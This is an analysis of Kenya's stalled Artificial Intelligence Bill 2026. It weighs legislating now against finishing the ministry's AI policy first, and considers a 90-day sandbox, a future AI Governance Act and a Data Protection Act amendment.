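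The committee can only make recommendations on the bill, and the full Senate decides whether it proceeds. Senators could accept the advice and vote the bill down at second reading, the main debate on its principles, or ignore the advice and go on to consider amendments. Nyamu could also withdraw the bill. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in a parliamentary monitoring group's bill tracker, listed the bill at second reading in August, with no recorded vote. No report of a vote had appeared by early December. The bill is therefore stalled but still pending, and it will lapse at the August 2027 election if Parliament does nothing.

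If the Senate passes the bill, the National Assembly must still consider it because it affects county governments, as Bowmans explains. Members there might object that the bill commits public money to a new office, since the Constitution lets only the National Assembly introduce money bills. The two houses have often fought over what counts as a money bill.

Some members of the National Assembly have shown interest in AI rules. CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* reports that one member, Marianne Kitany, introduced a motion for a comprehensive regulatory framework in 2025. Capital FM's *Kiarie seeks tougher safeguards as AI takes root in Kenya* (2026) reports that discussions in September involving another MP, John Kiarie, focused on whether existing laws were adequate or Kenya needed new ones.

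### The case for a law now

AI systems already make or shape decisions about people in Kenya. In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango names hiring, lending and insurance, and argues that institutions must answer for the outcomes rather than blame an algorithm. A policy cannot force them to do so because it does not change a loan applicant's legal rights.

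Onyango estimates that withdrawing the bill for a full redraft would leave Kenya without binding AI rules for at least 18 to 24 months. A lender that scores 20,000 loan applications a month would score 480,000 in two years. If its model treated market traders unfairly, most of those traders would never find out, and the lender would have no duty to check for the problem.

Supporters of a law can also point out that the policy is already months late and that the AI Strategy set no date for an act. An act with a commencement date is harder to postpone quietly. It could also set out the main duties now and leave technical details for regulations, as Kenya does on many other subjects.

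The evidence for urgency is uneven. Orembo documents the deepfakes herself, although she wants the policy to come first. iAfrica reports that the High Court issued an order on 6 February in response to an urgent petition, which argued that the absence of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality. The order came at an early stage and doesn't mean that the court agreed. CIPIT cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which in 2024 gave Kenya 8.79 out of 100 overall and 6.03 for human rights. These low scores confirm that protections are thin, but they don't show how many people have suffered as a result. A count of how often AI systems in Kenya wrongly refuse loans, jobs or benefits would be stronger evidence for urgency than any index, but nobody seems to have made one.

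Onyango proposes fixing the bill's faults by amending it in one more legislative session, which he thinks would take three to six months. That estimate is harder to believe now that the committee has rejected the bill more than five months after its deadline, though it looked reasonable when senators were starting work on the bill.

### The case for finishing the policy first

Passing an AI law now would fix institutions in place before Kenya has agreed on which ones it wants. The ministry proposes a Council that coordinates existing regulators, while Nyamu proposes a Commissioner with its own powers. If Parliament created the Commissioner first, the ministry would have to fit its Council around an office it had not planned, or persuade Parliament to reverse its decision. Onunga warns that premature legislation could entrench structures before the underlying policies, including the data governance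 policy, are settled.

Overlap between regulators would cost companies money. A lender, for example, already deals with the Central Bank and the data protection commissioner. Under the bill, the AI Commissioner "may" work with other bodies and may delegate powers to them, but the bill doesn't specify who decides when two regulators disagree. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi (Latif, 2026), also treats overlapping mandates as a problem. Onunga disagrees with many of the critics on this point. He sees the Commissioner as a coordinator who could reduce duplication, and he would have the office start with digital finance, health care and public services. That could work, but the bill gives the Commissioner enforcement powers and hardly any duties to coordinate.

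CIPIT also argues that the bill does not start from the AI systems Kenyans use or the harms they have seen, and that its treatment of harm focuses too much on synthetic media. The government could use a policy process to list those systems, decide which harms matter most, and estimate how many inspectors Kenya can afford. The ministry's draft does only part of this. Published accounts of it include no list of high-risk uses and no budget, so finishing the policy will not help legislators much unless the ministry adds them.

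Orembo, who wants the policy to come first, has a stake in it as a member of both the drafting committee and KICTANet's board. KICTANet's memorandum on the bill, which Onunga cites, raised the problems of overlap and compliance costs. Orembo and KICTANet would lose influence if Parliament settled the main questions without them. They may well be right, though, since people who have spent a year on the subject should know it better than most. The Senate committee's agreement is slightly stronger evidence that the policy should come first, because senators gain nothing obvious from deferring to a ministry.

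Kenya's experience with data protection is the most useful evidence on timing, and it supports both sides. The Data Protection Act came into force in November 2019, but the first commissioner took office a year later and the general regulations took about two years. Passing the AI Bill now would therefore not protect loan applicants immediately, especially since the bill leaves the risk criteria to regulations. However, the same delay would follow an act passed in 2028, which would push real enforcement to around 2030.

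The argument for finishing the policy first is persuasive for new institutions, because a badly designed regulator is hard to remove, but much less so for simple duties. Kenya could require lenders to tell applicants that software scored them, even if it hasn't yet chosen between a Council and a Commissioner.

### A 90-day sandbox

A third option, proposed in April 2026, is a 90-day sandbox in which Kenya would test AI products under supervision before deciding how to regulate them. This fits the AI Strategy, which put sandboxes before an act. It would also produce evidence that both camps lack about what the rules cost and which harms they catch.

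Ninety days is long enough for some products. A mobile lender that makes 30-day loans could follow three rounds of borrowing and repayment, compare how its model treats salaried workers and traders, and record how many hours the impact assessment took. A total of 40 hours would make the complaint about crushing costs look weak, while 900 would mean the drafters needed to simplify the form.

Ninety days is too short for other trials. If three hospitals testing X-ray software together saw 12 tuberculosis patients with HIV each month, they would have 36 cases after 90 days, too few to estimate reliably how many the software misses. A crop-advice service would need at least a full growing season. The organisers could make 90 days the first checkpoint and extend the trial where results came in slowly.

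Existing regulators can run sandbox trials in their own fields without the AI Bill, but they can't suspend an act of Parliament, so a lender in a trial would still have to follow the Data Protection Act. The Standard's article argues that sandboxes will help local innovation only if they favour Kenyan-led projects, cost little to enter and offer a clear route to market. CIPIT finds the bill's definition of a sandbox too thin, and prefers one in which regulators use what they learn to write better rules. That would require the organisers to publish the results, including unfavourable ones.

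The sandbox's main weakness as an alternative to law is that companies choose whether to join, and a lender with an unfair model has a strong incentive not to.

### The AI Governance Act

The ministry does want a law eventually. Its draft commits the government to an AI Governance Act, which would create the Council and turn the draft's main proposals into enforceable duties. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026), published in July, two weeks before the draft, described the government as building its approach through a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law. So the dispute with Nyamu is mostly about who writes the act, what goes into it and when.

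The draft gives no date for the act, as far as published accounts show. If the Cabinet adopted the policy in March 2027 and the ministry took six months to write a bill, the bill would be ready just after the general election. A new Parliament with new committees would have to start from the beginning, and passing the act before mid-2028 would be quick.

The ministry could save time by borrowing from the rival Senate bill. The public register of high-risk systems, the assessment before deployment and the review of the act every three years are worth keeping. The Commissioner's powers to inspect and demand records could go to existing regulators or to the Council, with one body named to settle disputes. The deepfake offence and the prison terms for paperwork offences need to be completely rewritten. Senators and members of the public have already spent months on this text, and it would be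 a waste to discard their comments because they were made on a different bill.

Parliament could also pass a short amendment to the Data Protection Act before the election. The amendment could require organisations to tell people when software has scored or ranked them, and extend the right to human review to cases where an employee merely approves the software's answer. The data protection commissioner can already issue fines, so Kenya would not need a new regulator. The amendment would not cover AI systems that process no personal data, but it would help the loan applicant and would not commit Kenya to either the Council or the Commissioner.
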